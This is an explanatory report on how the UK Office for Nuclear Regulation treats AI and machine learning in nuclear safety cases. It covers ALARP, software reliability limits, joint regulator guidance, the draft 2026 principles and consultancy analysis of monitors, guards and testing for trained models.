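# UK Office for Nuclear Regulation guidance on AI and machine learning in nuclear safety cases

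## What a British nuclear safety case must show

The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) licenses nuclear sites in Great Britain and enforces safety law on them. It also regulates nuclear security, the transport of radioactive material, and safeguards (the accounting that guards against diversion of nuclear material to weapons). The companies that run these sites have begun to use artificial intelligence, or want to, for jobs such as surveying contaminated buildings, steering robots and analysing maintenance regimes. ONR has no separate rulebook for AI. In its policy on AI, ONR (2024) describes its framework as technology-neutral, meaning that AI is subject to the same regulatory principles as any other technology. What ONR would accept from a machine-learning system therefore depends first on what it expects of any technology.

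Most of those expectations are goals. A prescriptive rule fixes a result or a method, such as a numerical dose limit or a duty to consult a named party. A goal-setting rule sets an aim and lets the dutyholder decide how to meet it. The dutyholder is the organisation legally responsible for safety, which on a licensed site is the licensee. British nuclear law contains both kinds of rule, including fixed limits on workers' radiation doses, but the duties that matter most for new technology are goals. An operator is therefore free to try something new but must prove that it is safe enough.

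### The legal chain

Under the Nuclear Installations Act 1965, nobody may install or operate the kinds of nuclear installation the Act defines without a licence from ONR, which may attach conditions in the interests of safety. ONR attaches the same 36 standard conditions to every site licence (39 Essex Chambers, *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing*).

The central requirement is Licence Condition 23, under which the licensee must produce "an adequate safety case" for any operation that may affect safety. The safety case must demonstrate that the operation is safe and identify the limits and conditions it needs. These are called operating rules, and the licensee must keep to them at all times. In its August 2026 inspection guide to the condition, ONR includes maintenance, testing and waste storage as operations. A machine-learning tool that helps to sort waste drums could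 fall within the condition as readily as one in a reactor control room, if its errors could affect safety.

The standard of safety comes from a second statute, the Health and Safety at Work etc. Act 1974. Sections 2 and 3 require every employer, nuclear or not, to protect employees and everyone else "so far as is reasonably practicable". Engineers and regulators usually say "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP, and ONR treats the two phrases as the same test when assessing safety. Where a risk concerns nuclear safety, ONR expects the dutyholder to use the safety case to show that it has met its duties under the 1974 Act.

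### The standing of ONR's guidance

Neither Act describes what an adequate case looks like. Inspectors instead use the Safety Assessment Principles (SAPs) and, beneath them, Technical Assessment Guides (TAGs), which each cover one subject in more detail. The current SAPs date from 2014. ONR began consulting on a replacement in July 2026, and according to its *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles* (2026), the final version was due that December.

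The SAPs are mostly not law. In the consultation draft of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities* (2026), eight fundamental principles use "must" because they closely follow legal and international obligations, and the rest use "should". A dutyholder may base a case on another approach, and inspectors have to consider it on its merits, but they will need assurance that it achieves a safety outcome equivalent to what the principles would have delivered.

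The guidance is not law, but ONR ranks published regulatory guidance second only to formally approved codes of practice in the weight it would probably carry in court. An operator who follows the guidance can cite it as an accepted benchmark, while one who departs from it has to show from scratch that their approach is equivalent.

### How the ALARP test works

ONR's technical assessment guide *Regulating duties to reduce risks to ALARP* (NS-TAST-GD-005, reissued in October 2025) gives the fullest account of the test. The test has four elements, which build on one another, although no statute sets them out as a sequence.

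**Tolerability.** ONR first looks at how large the risk is. Its framework has three regions: unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable. The 2026 draft SAPs call the upper boundary the basic safety level and the lower one the regulatory focus level. For an individual's risk of death from radiation accidents, on or off the site, they are:

- basic safety level: 1 in 10,000 a year;
- regulatory focus level: 1 in 1,000,000 a year.

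ONR regards a risk above the first figure as unacceptable and gives it close attention. Inspectors should not press for further improvement when the risk is below the second figure, provided that the estimate of the risk is credible. The requirement for a credible estimate matters for any equipment whose failure rate is hard to estimate.

ONR uses these figures to direct its effort, but they do not determine whether a dutyholder has obeyed the law. A dutyholder may have done everything reasonably practicable and still have a risk in the unacceptable region, or have a broadly acceptable risk without yet having shown that it is ALARP. The October 2025 guide still calls the lower boundary the basic safety objective and treats it as an aim for new facilities where reasonably practicable. In the 2026 draft, ONR calls it the regulatory focus level and warns against reading it as a target. In March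 2026 the government promised an independent expert panel to review how the whole framework is interpreted, in a statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2026).

**Relevant good practice** is the set of controls that typically bring a risk down to ALARP in similar circumstances. For most familiar hazards, it saves working out the controls from scratch. "Good" means good enough, since the law does not demand the best practice available anywhere. The practice must also fit the circumstances, which takes some care to establish. Sources range from approved codes, regulators' guidance and national or international standards to unwritten but well-established industry habits.

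Relevant good practice has no basis in statute. *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul* (Wangmo, 2026) reports that ONR restated this in a separate policy in 2026. A dutyholder may choose another route to ALARP, but ONR does not usually accept a lower standard of protection than current good practice achieves. ONR concedes in the ALARP guide that relevant good practice is "less helpful for novel or unusual circumstances", where existing practice is usually only the starting point for a more detailed demonstration.

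**Comparison of options.** Where good practice is lacking, the dutyholder has to compare the alternatives and justify its choice, which the industry calls optioneering. ONR wants more rigour in these cases. It expects the comparison to begin with the safest option and to include partial measures and combinations. Eliminating a hazard ranks above reducing it, which ranks above controlling it. Among controls, robust engineered protection ranks above procedures that people must remember to follow. The dutyholder should record every option it considered and the reasons for its choice.

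**Gross disproportion.** The dutyholder must then identify what more it could do to reduce the risk and justify any measure it does not take. It may refuse a measure only if the money, time or trouble involved would be grossly disproportionate to the reduction in risk. This rule goes back to a 1949 Court of Appeal case, *Edwards v National Coal Board*. It favours safety, because the dutyholder must still take a measure whose burden somewhat outweighs its benefit. Whether the dutyholder can afford the measure is irrelevant.

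No legal authority specifies how much disproportion is "gross". At the public inquiry into the Sizewell B power station, John Locke, a former head of the Health and Safety Executive, suggested a factor of up to three for risks to workers, and for risks to the public about two where the risk is low and about ten where it is higher. Suppose an accident has a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year and would cause harm valued at £50 million, and a new safety device would prevent it for the plant's remaining 20 years. The expected harm is £5,000 a year, so the device is worth £100,000 before any discounting of future years. The dutyholder could refuse the device only if it cost more than £200,000 with a factor of two, or more than £1 million with a factor of ten.

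ONR does not accept a case that rests on cost-benefit analysis alone, because the test is primarily qualitative and many of the inputs to the analysis are uncertain. A dutyholder may not use cost-benefit analysis to reject relevant good practice unless the alternative is demonstrably as good or better.

A test that relies on judgement leaves room for disagreement about how much evidence is needed. Operators have complained that it can be hard to tell when "enough evidence is enough", and that this uncertainty leads to over-cautious decisions and extra cost. In November 2025 the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero responded with *Ways of Working* (2025), which it drew up with the Ministry of Defence, the industry and the regulators. The document has one overarching principle, to focus on optimisation and an appropriate approach to risk, and nine supporting principles on matters such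 as early engagement, clear communication and respect for earlier decisions. Under these principles, a dutyholder may sometimes rely on judgement and order-of-magnitude estimates instead of extensive analysis, and regulators should be open to good practice that is still emerging. The document covers how operators and regulators should discuss evidence without adding or removing any requirements, so it offers little help to an operator with a weak case. It also cautions regulators against becoming so involved in a project that they seem to have approved it before the formal assessment.

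### From claim to evidence

A safety case must set out its reasoning so that someone else can check it. ONR's TAG *Safety cases* calls for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. A claim is an assertion about safety that the dutyholder can show to be true with appropriate confidence. An argument is the reasoning that supports the claim, with its assumptions stated. Evidence is the facts on which the argument rests, such as calculations, test results, operating records and data on how people perform a task. ONR does not prescribe a notation or layout.

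Workers handle plutonium in gloveboxes, which are sealed cabinets with gloves built into the walls. Too much plutonium in one place can start a nuclear chain reaction, and the risk depends on its mass, its arrangement and the materials around it. ONR's inspection guide gives an example of a clear operating rule that reduces these factors to a count, allowing no more than one container of a given type in a given glovebox at any time. In a safety case for this rule, the claim might be that no chain reaction can start in the glovebox, in normal work or after a foreseeable mistake. The argument would be that one full container holds far less than the dangerous amount, and that even two together would stay below it. The evidence would include the physics calculations, tests of the computer code used for them, records of what the containers hold, and a study of how reliably workers keep count.

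Defence in depth means providing several independent barriers so that the failure of one does not lead straight to harm. The draft SAPs divide it into five levels, which the right-hand column illustrates with invented examples for the same glovebox.

| Level | Purpose | In the glovebox |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Prevent abnormal operation | Small containers and the limit of one |
| 2 | Detect and control abnormal operation | A check at each transfer reveals a second container |
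| 3 | Control the faults that the design must withstand | Two containers together still cannot start a chain reaction |
| 4 | Control severe conditions and limit their consequences | An alarm detects a chain reaction and workers leave at once |
| 5 | Reduce the harm from a significant release | Emergency response on and off the site |

The levels should be independent of one another where possible. In the glovebox, the physical margin at level 3 is useful because it holds even if the worker at level 2 miscounts.

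Under what ONR calls the graded approach, the depth of the demonstration depends on the risk. A glovebox that holds only traces of plutonium needs a far shorter case than one in which a mistake could kill. Where the hazard is high, or knowledge of the risk is uncertain, ONR considers the harm that could occur rather than an estimate of its likelihood, so a dutyholder cannot justify a shorter case with a low probability that nobody can verify.

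A long safety case can still be inadequate. An appendix to ONR's guide discusses the loss of an RAF Nimrod aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006, which killed 14 service personnel. Charles Haddon-Cave QC, who led the independent review, found that the aircraft's safety case could be fully accessed from only one computer terminal, at the contractor BAE Systems, and that operators at the aircraft's base did not know it existed. He also criticised safety cases that set out to argue that a platform is safe instead of examining why it might not be.

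### Machine learning and the missing precedent

A machine learning model is a program that acquires its behaviour from data, whereas conventional software follows rules written by a programmer. In supervised learning, the most common form, developers give the model many examples labelled with the right answer, such as photographs of waste drums marked "corroded" or "sound". A training procedure then adjusts the model's internal numbers until its answers mostly match the labels. A fixed model keeps those numbers unchanged after training, so engineers can test the same version that goes into service. A continuously learning model keeps adjusting them in use, so its behaviour may come to differ from what the safety case describes.

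The ALARP test, which requires a dutyholder to show that risks are as low as reasonably practicable, applies to both kinds. The easiest way to support that argument is to cite precedent, but precedent was scarce in April 2024, when ONR reported that nobody in the civil nuclear sector had yet used AI to deliver a critical safety or security function. Without an operating record from such use, there is little relevant good practice to draw on, so a dutyholder has to argue more of the case from first principles.

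## What ONR's documents ask of software and of AI

A dutyholder who has to argue from first principles can start from ONR's detailed expectations for software that protects a nuclear plant, because a trained model runs as software. The main one is ESS.27, a principle in the 2014 SAPs. ONR's *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), usually known as TAG 46, explains how inspectors should apply it. Issue 7 of the guide, dated December 2023, made no technical changes and is due for a major review in December 2026. The SAPs and TAG 46 are both formal guidance to inspectors. ONR's texts on AI are newer and shorter, and most carry less authority.

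### The two legs of a software justification

Engineers can use the records of similar pumps to estimate how often a pump will fail from wear. Software fails when an input exposes a mistake that people made in specifying or writing it, and every copy then fails in the same way. Engineers call this a systematic failure. ONR considers computer-based systems so complex that traditional methods of reliability assessment usually cannot deal with them. An international group of regulators, in a common position on safety-critical software that ONR publishes, treats it as widely accepted that an assessment must cover how people specified, designed and coded the product, as well as tests of the finished code.

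ESS.27 applies to safety systems, which exist only to respond to faults, such as a system that shuts down a reactor when it overheats. Inspectors may also apply it to safety-related systems, which help operate the plant but also help keep it safe. The dutyholder first has to justify using a computer at all. If several different systems protect against the same serious fault and one of them is computer-based, ONR expects at least one of the others to work without a computer. The dutyholder then has to justify the software in two parts, or "legs".

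Production excellence, the first leg, covers everything from the initial specification to the commissioned system. Developers should follow current technical standards for safety software, work under a modern quality management system, and test every function of the system. People who took no part in the specification or design should check each phase against the one before it, and the whole system against its specification. After installation, a further test should show that the system works correctly with the plant.

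The second leg consists of independent confidence-building measures. A team independent of the suppliers examines the finished product, the process that produced it and the adequacy of the tests. It should use different methods from the suppliers' wherever reasonably practicable. One common technique is static analysis, in which a tool examines the code without running it. The team normally starts only when the manufacturer has finished its own checks, because the purpose is to assess what will go into service. Before using a new and unproven technique, the team must demonstrate especially thoroughly that it works.

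Few products meet every standard, so ONR allows compensating activities for weaknesses in the first leg, provided they address the particular weakness. If a supplier kept poor records of its code reviews, for example, the dutyholder might compensate by running a static analysis of the code. It could not then count the same analysis as an independent measure for the second leg, and would need something suitably different, such as an analysis with another tool. Extra strength in one leg may reduce what ONR expects of the other, but both must be sound.

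The second leg also tests the first. If the independent team finds a significant number of faults, this casts doubt on the process that let them through. The dutyholder then has to correct the faults, re-examine that process for similar errors elsewhere, and repeat enough of the independent checks to restore confidence.

Most of the detail comes from International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) standards. For nuclear power plants, IEC 61513 covers the whole system, IEC 60880 covers software for the most important safety functions (category A), and IEC 62138 covers software for the less important categories B and C. Other nuclear sites, such as chemical plants that process fuel, use the general industrial standard IEC 61508. None of these standards is mandatory, but following them greatly helps the case for production excellence, and the dutyholder should justify each departure.

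TAG 46 adds that, for the most important systems, tests should exercise every line of code and the branches and paths through it, and engineers should translate the machine code back into a form they can compare with the specification. A reactor safety system might then run on site for 12 months before active commissioning, when radioactive material is introduced. ONR also suggests that programmers should nest instructions no more than four deep. These expectations are meant for programs that people wrote and can read, so they suit a trained model badly. Neither the main text of TAG 46 nor its appendices on assessing and substantiating software mention AI or machine learning.

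### Limits on reliability claims

There is a limit to the reliability that can be claimed for software, even when its case is strong on both legs. ONR expresses reliability as the probability that a system fails when the plant needs it. The limit depends on the importance of the safety function, which also sets the system's class. IEC 61508 grades the rigour of development by safety integrity level (SIL), from 1 to 4, with 4 the most demanding.

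| Safety function and system | Expected rigour | Usual claim | Strongest claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Category A, class 1 | SIL 4 | 1 failure in 10,000 demands | 1 in 10,000 |
| Category B, class 2 | SIL 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Category C, class 3 | SIL 1 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR thinks 1 in 10,000 is the lowest probability of failure that anyone can justify for a single computer-based safety system with current techniques, though it accepts that better techniques could change that. The number of tests needed helps to explain this limit. If a system's true probability of failure is *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Showing with 99% confidence that *p* is no higher than 1 in 10,000 takes about 46,000 tests without a failure, because a system with *p* at that value would have only a 1% chance of passing them all. A claim of 1 in 100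 would need only about 460. The tests must also resemble the demands that the plant will make. ONR recommends this kind of statistical testing to support the engineering argument, not to replace it.

A dutyholder who makes no robust case for the software should generally claim no better than about 3 failures in 10 demands. A system with this claim adds little to the safety case, but it avoids most of the work ESS.27 requires.

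A dutyholder also cannot avoid the limit by combining several low-integrity safety-related systems. If three such systems each failed independently on 3 demands in 10, all three would fail together on fewer than 3 demands in 100. ONR would still allow a combined claim of only about 1 failure in 10 demands, because a shared software fault could disable them all at once. To claim higher reliability, the dutyholder may have to justify each one as a safety system.

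### The April 2024 policy

ONR first set out how this regime treats AI in an April 2024 policy, after two Secretaries of State asked it to show how its approach matched the five principles in the government's white paper on AI regulation. The policy explains ONR's position to government and industry but contains no criteria for assessing a model.

ONR takes the first two government principles, safety and explainability, together. How well a dutyholder must be able to explain an AI system depends on how much the safety case relies on it. If conventional measures working alongside the AI can control the risk, the dutyholder need only show that a failure of the AI could not lead to harm. If the AI itself performs a critical function, ONR expects a fuller explanation. For example, if a model steers a robot arm near a storage tank and a mechanical stop prevents the arm from reaching the tank,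 the case could rest mainly on the stop. Without the stop, the dutyholder would have to explain why the model will never steer the arm into the tank, which is much harder. ONR acknowledges that tight constraints can also make an AI system less useful.

ONR meets the other three government principles mostly with arrangements that it already had:

- **Accountability.** A dutyholder may pass some governance tasks to its suppliers, but it keeps the legal responsibility.
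- **Contestability.** Workers and others can raise concerns about AI through ONR's existing channels for whistleblowing and complaints.
- **Fairness.** ONR does not expect AI in nuclear safety or security functions to discriminate against people or undermine their rights, though it will keep the question under review.

The policy therefore helps dutyholders who can base the safety case on something other than the AI. It is less helpful to those who want to rely on the AI itself for protection. ONR also promised to publish new guidance within twelve months for its inspectors on regulating AI.

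### The paper with the American and Canadian regulators

In September 2024 ONR, the Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). According to ONR's *New paper's international considerations for AI in the nuclear sector* (2024), international regulators had never worked together on principles for AI in the sector before. The joint paper has less formal standing than a TAG. A disclaimer at the front says that readers should not treat the paper as requirements or guidance from any of the three bodies, and if one regulator accepts a use of AI, the others can still reject it.

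The regulators sort uses of AI into four regions, based on how much the AI does without people and how much its failure would matter.

| | AI informs or assists people | AI acts under supervision or alone |
|---|---|---|
| **Failure could significantly affect safety or security** | Region three, such as a tool that helps to design or maintain safety systems | Region four, such as AI-optimised control and protection |
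| **Failure has little or no effect** | Region one, with the most freedom to deploy | Region two, with more need to keep the model up to date |

Regions three and four differ mainly in how much time people have to check the AI's output. In region three, an engineer can check a proposed design for a safety system before anyone builds it, although a missed mistake could still be serious. In region four, people may be unable to check the output before the system acts on it, so either the AI has to work properly or a more robust system has to cope when it does not.

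The model is a way to think about risk, not to measure it. It can mislead a dutyholder who judges the significance of failure too narrowly. The regulators give the example of an AI system that analyses maintenance records for a power station's turbines and recommends less maintenance. If poorly maintained turbines trip more often, the reactor will too, and its safety systems will face more demands than they should. A dutyholder may overlook this risk because the turbines are not part of the reactor's protection.

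For any of the regions, the three regulators advise developers to start from existing nuclear standards, even though these were not written for AI. Suppose an operator wants an AI system to advise staff in a reactor control room. No standard covers that exact use, but there are standards for control rooms, for safety software and for classifying systems by importance. The operator would identify the most suitable ones, work out where the AI's unusual features prevent it from applying them, and find another way to control the remaining risk. That might be a technique for studying how the AI could fail, or a conventional system to which the standards fully apply. The regulators thought AI-specific consensus standards for the nuclear industry were unlikely to be available soon.

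The regulators also repeat the usual engineering advice to choose the simplest technology that will do the job, and warn that AI may be the wrong choice. When AI is the right choice, they favour surrounding it with simpler equipment. For example, a conventional monitor or guard could limit the AI component's outputs to a range already known to be safe. They give this advice because, they acknowledge, no method exists for quantifying the probability that an AI component will fail, so confidence in the whole system may have to come from its architecture. The lack of such a method matters a great deal for the reliability limits in TAG 46.

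A human supervisor is a less dependable safeguard. Reactor operators trust their gauges because the gauges are predictable and a wrong reading is usually easy to spot. People may stop checking an AI system that is nearly always right, and then they are no longer an effective backup. The regulators suggest alarms for doubtful performance, displays of the AI's uncertainty, and training in how to take over. They also accept that some failures are tolerable. For example, the benefit of using a robot in a glovebox to spare workers a radiation dose may far outweigh a negligible risk that the robot damages the containment.

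### The 2026 revision of the principles

Revising the SAPs gave ONR a chance to add expectations for AI to its main guidance. The consultation on the draft closed on 18 September 2026. Until ONR publishes a final version, the draft has no force as guidance and its wording may change.

In part 12 of ONR's *Safety assessment principles for nuclear facilities (2026 edition)*, principle EDS.21 covers the subject previously covered by ESS.27. Its title is "Programmable safety systems", where the 2014 edition has "computer-based". In the accompanying consultation document, ONR (2026) cites programmable chips as the reason for the change. Engineers configure the logic of these chips after manufacture, and it can contain the same kinds of design mistake as software. TAG 46 already treats such chips as software, so the new title matches existing practice.

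Neither EDS.21 nor its explanatory text mentions machine learning, but the principle covers any safety system that relies on software, so it would apply to one that uses a trained model. It keeps the two legs in a shorter form. Dutyholders should use a good production process, with appropriate standards and quality management, and have someone independent assess both the process and the resulting design. Where they cannot demonstrate that one system is reliable enough, they may use several different systems, each with a lower reliability requirement. The principle no longer includes the detail on testing and compensating measures, so more has to be explained in TAG 46.

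Other parts of the draft are relevant to AI without naming it. Under EDS.19, nobody should be able to alter a safety system's logic or data except through secure maintenance facilities under strict control. A model that kept learning in service would be very hard to reconcile with that. EDS.22 covers safety-related systems, including indications that might inform operators' actions, so an AI tool that only gives advice could need its own justification. Under EHF.2, designers should allow for the time and information people need to take over when an automated function fails.

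ONR has said it may revise the SAPs again after 2026 for topics that need more time, and it asked respondents which future technologies a later edition should cover. Machine learning in safety systems would be an obvious candidate.

### AI as an author of safety cases

The draft addresses AI directly in one place, where it discusses using AI to write a safety case. This is separate from using AI in the plant. An operator might use a language model to draft the case for an ordinary crane, or write the case for an AI-controlled crane by conventional methods.

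Under principle SC.3 of the draft, the owner of a safety case should apply enough oversight to be sure that anything AI has generated is fit for purpose. Where AI has had "a substantial influence over content or analysis", the case should make this clear. A language model can produce a fluent argument whose evidence does not support its conclusion, and a reviewer who knows AI was used can check for this.

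Inspectors already have similar guidance. The TAG on safety cases, which ONR published in June 2026, replaced two older guides without fundamentally changing their standards, but it added a paragraph on AI. ONR describes this paragraph as high-level guidance that sets "some initial expectations" until it revises the SAPs. The paragraph covers AI used to draft text, compile arguments or carry out safety analysis, and it is stricter than the draft on disclosure. The TAG calls for a safety case to disclose where and how AI was used, whereas SC.3 calls for disclosure only when the influence is substantial. If the final SAPs keep that threshold, dutyholders will need to know which version applies to minor uses, such as tidying prose.

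ONR has used AI in the same way itself. Its announced plan for reviewing the SAPs included a phase of AI-enhanced drafting (ONR, 2025). The consultation document confirms that ONR used AI, with human oversight, to make the principles clearer. It does not identify the AI system or the passages affected, so readers cannot judge whether AI substantially influenced the text.

These documents set out what ONR will expect to see, but none of them contains an example of a trained model that met those expectations. An operator can claim no better than 1 failure in 10,000 demands for a single computer-based safety system, but has no accepted method for working out how close an AI component comes to that figure.

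## Why a trained model is hard to justify

ONR has commissioned Adelard, a London consultancy that specialises in assuring critical computer systems, to study why AI components are so hard to assess. Adelard's 2021 report, *The Impact of AI/ML on Nuclear Regulation*, compares ONR's principles with the way developers build AI. Two more Adelard reports followed in March 2026. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* covers the technical problems, and *Route Map for regulating and deploying AI/ML systems* covers how the industry could deal with them. All three reports consist of analysis and advice, with no experiments, and their recommendations are not ONR policy.

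Their main value is a detailed argument that production excellence and independent confidence-building both become weaker when the software is a trained model. The argument concerns models that stay fixed after training. Adelard thinks models that keep learning will be infeasible to justify in most cases, because a dutyholder would have to show that every possible change in behaviour is safe.

### How training undermines the two legs

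The usual justification for software starts from a specification that covers every input. Adelard points out that people tend to use AI where nobody can write one. If engineers could state the right output for every input, they could probably write a conventional program. The written requirement for an AI component is therefore brief, such as "identify corroded drums", and the training examples have to supply the rest. Suppose a few drums have rust-coloured paint. A programmer would have to decide how to treat them, but a model will use whatever pattern best fits the labelled photographs, which may be the wrong one. In Adelard's example, a model meant to find abnormalities in X-ray images could instead learn to recognise the name of the hospital where most of the positive cases came from.

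This affects both legs. Production excellence depends on checking each phase of development against the one before it, but much of the specification here is a collection of labelled photographs. Independent assessors cannot list every way the component could fail, because nobody has fully defined what counts as correct. As a partial answer, Adelard proposes justifying the data as carefully as the software, by showing that the data is relevant, accurate and sufficient. Adelard accepts that no data set will cover everything the system meets in service.

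In conventional software, a reviewer can trace a requirement through the design to particular lines of code. A trained model's behaviour comes instead from a large set of numbers that the training procedure adjusted together, and nobody can point to the ones that detect corrosion, for example. A good development process therefore gives much less assurance for most machine-learning models, because reviewers cannot see how a mistake in the data affects the trained model.

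Independent assessors can still use static analysis on the program that runs the model. This is worth doing because errors in that program can be dangerous. In the 2021 report, Adelard cites a robotics system in which a numerical error in the supporting software could cause uncontrolled acceleration. But static analysis does not examine the learned numbers. Tests that exercise every line of code, which ONR expects in TAG 46 for the most important systems, also leave those numbers largely unchecked. A typical neural network runs almost the same instructions on every photograph, so a handful of photographs could exercise nearly all the code and reveal little about how well the model classifies drums. Assessors must therefore rely mostly on black-box testing, in which they supply inputs and examine outputs but cannot follow what happens in between. Simple models such as decision trees are easier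 to inspect, though they may perform less well.

Correcting an error in a trained model is also harder. In a conventional program, a programmer can often change a few lines and show that the rest still works as before. Developers usually correct a model by changing the data or the training procedure and training it again, which can alter its answers on any input, including ones it used to get right. Even the order of the training examples can significantly affect the result. Each correction therefore requires a full set of new tests, and developers who keep retraining until the model passes may end up fitting it to the tests. The dutyholder would probably also have to repeat all the checks in the independent leg after each correction.

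The errors of a fixed model are systematic in principle, like those of other software. Engineers normally deal with systematic failures by finding and removing their causes, but they cannot work out which inputs will make a trained model fail. Adelard considers it more practical to treat the errors as random and estimate how often they occur. Engineers have good methods for random failures, but many trace a failure to a particular part, such as a worn valve, and a model has no comparable parts. Production excellence can therefore no longer aim to remove every fault, and independent assessment has to rely heavily on statistics.

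Engineers cannot predict a fixed model's answer to an input they have not tried. For example, it might label a drum as corroded in one photograph and as sound in another taken from slightly to the left. People sometimes call this problem non-determinism, which is misleading because the model will normally give the same answer whenever it receives the same photograph.

Ordinary software is usually more predictable between test points than a trained model. If an alarm stays silent at 20 and 79 degrees and sounds at 80, an engineer who has read the code can be confident that it will stay silent at 50. A trained model may fail far from any obvious boundary, so passing tests at two nearby points is only weak evidence that it will work between them.

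Better standards could eventually strengthen production excellence. ISO/IEC TR 5469, a 2024 technical report, gives guidance on using AI inside safety functions, using conventional safety functions to protect AI-controlled equipment, and using AI to develop safety functions. It is intended to be consistent with IEC 61508. But in March 2026 Adelard judged that AI standards were not yet mature enough to be a solid basis for assessing deployed systems. In 2021 it had also criticised ISO 22737, a standard for low-speed automated driving, for excluding machine-learning sensors and requiring only about five tests.

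### What testing can show

If assessors treat errors as random, they can use the same arithmetic as for other software. To claim with 95% confidence that the probability of failure per test is no more than *p*, they need *n* tests without a failure, where (1 − *p*)ⁿ is no more than 0.05. For a probability of 1 in 1,000, *n* must be at least ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999, or about 3,000.

| Claimed probability of failure | Failure-free tests needed at 95% confidence |
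|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 29 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 |

A single failure would raise the number of tests needed to demonstrate a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 to about 4,700. If the developers then retrained the model, the count would start again from zero. Someone also has to establish the right answer for each test, and Adelard doubts that people can do this on a large scale. Labelling 30,000 photographs at one minute each would take 500 hours.

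These numbers are large but not impossible, and they are small for a class 3 system, where the usual claim is 1 in 10. The tests must also be independent of one another and representative of real use, which is harder to achieve.

Frames from the same video are not independent. In the 2021 report, Adelard examined published results for software that tracks pedestrians. One of the better systems detected about 76% of pedestrian appearances in the test videos, but it lost about 22% of the pedestrians for more than 80% of their time on screen. Random misses would have caused hardly any losses that long, so the system was probably missing the same people in frame after frame. A thousand frames of one person may therefore provide little more evidence than a single frame.

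Tests can also stop being representative after the model enters service. Suppose the drum classifier is wrong on 1 in 10,000 well-lit photographs but on 1 in 10 dim ones, and that 1 test photograph in 1,000 is dim. Its overall probability of failure is about 1 in 5,000, and it has a better than even chance of passing 3,000 tests without an error. If the lamps in the store then age until 1 photograph in 10 is dim, the probability of failure rises to about 1 in 100. The test result no longer applies, even though the model has not changed. Engineers call this kind of change in the inputs data drift, and worn sensors or new ways of operating the plant can also cause it.

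Plant faults are particularly difficult because they are often when a safety function matters most, yet they make up a tiny fraction of operating data. Developers can add more examples of faults, but the data then no longer matches normal use. They can simulate faults, but even a detailed simulation simplifies the plant, and small differences in data can affect a model unpredictably. Splitting one dataset into training and test sets does not solve the problem either, because both sets have the same gaps.

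In 2021 Adelard suggested that conservative Bayesian inference could help where tests are scarce. Assessors start with a limited belief based on earlier evidence, such as 90% confidence that the probability of failure is below a certain figure. Many probability distributions fit that belief, and the assessors use the one that gives the most pessimistic answer after accounting for the test results. They do not have to specify a complete prior distribution, but they still have to justify the initial belief. Much of that justification would come from the development process, where the evidence for a trained model is weak.

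### Monitors and guards

Adelard concludes that an AI component cannot currently achieve the reliability of conventional software. It recommends justifying the whole AI-modulated system, which includes the equipment, people, data and procedures around the model. The dutyholder could argue that the system tolerates the AI's errors, that other parts of the system stop those errors from causing harm, or that the AI removes more risk than it adds. The last argument might work for a glovebox robot, provided that recovering the robot after a breakdown is no more dangerous than doing the job by hand.

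Monitors detect trouble and guards limit what the AI can do. Adelard divides monitors into three kinds:

- **Environment monitors** check that conditions match those the model was trained for. A light sensor could stop the drum classifier when the store is too dark. An unfamiliar kind of drum would be much harder to detect.
- **Health monitors** look for signs of uncertainty inside the model. Many models produce a confidence score, but Adelard warns against treating it as a probability, because there is little evidence that it matches the chance of being right.
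- **Behaviour monitors** keep the output within limits that engineers have shown to be safe. An interlock could hold a valve within a fixed range whatever setting the model produces.

A monitor also needs a safe state to move to, such as stopping a robot, and enough time to get there.

Strict limits on an AI's outputs can remove the reason for using it, just as a vehicle that never moves is safe but has no use. Adelard adds that if every output within the limits is safe, a random number generator restricted to those limits would be safe too. Limits can therefore make the risk tolerable without making it ALARP, and the dutyholder still has to show that the AI is better than a simpler alternative.

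The approach works best when wrong answers are easy to recognise. If a model proposes hundreds of designs for a component and conventional software can reliably check each one, it does not matter if most fail.

### Risk tables and deployment stages

To help decide where to start, Adelard sets out two simple risk tables. One ranks systems by how much the AI does without people.

| Level of autonomy | Relative risk |
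|---|---|
| Provides information | Low |
| Gives advice that a person must accept | Low |
| Takes limited actions, with some supervision | Medium |
| Plans and carries out complex actions | High |

The other combines the effect of a failure with how easily conventional monitors or people could detect it.

| Effect on safety functions | Detectable failures | Undetectable failures |
|---|---|---|
| None | Low | Low |
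| Minor | Low | Medium |
| Significant | Medium | High |

Neither table measures absolute risk. Advice can be dangerous if it misleads operators about a critical decision, and the detectability table leaves out the frequency of failure because it may be very hard to estimate. A dutyholder also has to judge in advance whether failures will be detectable, but Adelard itself argues that nobody can list all of a model's failures. When in doubt, it would be safer to assume that failures are undetectable.

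Adelard then proposes introducing AI in four stages, so the industry can learn from simple systems before trying critical ones. The 2026 route map gives no specific application for the last stage, so the example in that row comes from the 2021 report.

| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Minimal safety risk | A model predicts which parts need maintenance |
| Safety-related risk that the wider system can limit | A model can shut equipment down, with a conventional system as backup |
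| Some safety-related risk that is difficult to limit | A neural network controls equipment that has a safe state, and a simpler decision tree can veto its outputs |
| Safety-critical, with tight restrictions on the AI | A control system needs an operator's authorisation for key decisions |

It can be hard to tell which stage a system belongs to. Maintenance prediction appears under minimal risk, but ONR and its American and Canadian counterparts used turbine maintenance as their example of an easily overlooked risk. The dutyholder would need to show that the AI's errors could not have such indirect effects.

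### Plausible errors and human supervision

A guard stops only the errors it can detect. Suppose a model produces a dangerous output 1 time in 100, and a guard fails to block 1 in 1,000 of the dangerous outputs it can detect. If it can detect all of them, and the model and guard fail independently, a dangerous output gets through 1 time in 100,000. But if 10% of the dangerous outputs look normal to the guard, one gets through about 1 time in 1,000, and making the guard more reliable on the other 90% barely helps.

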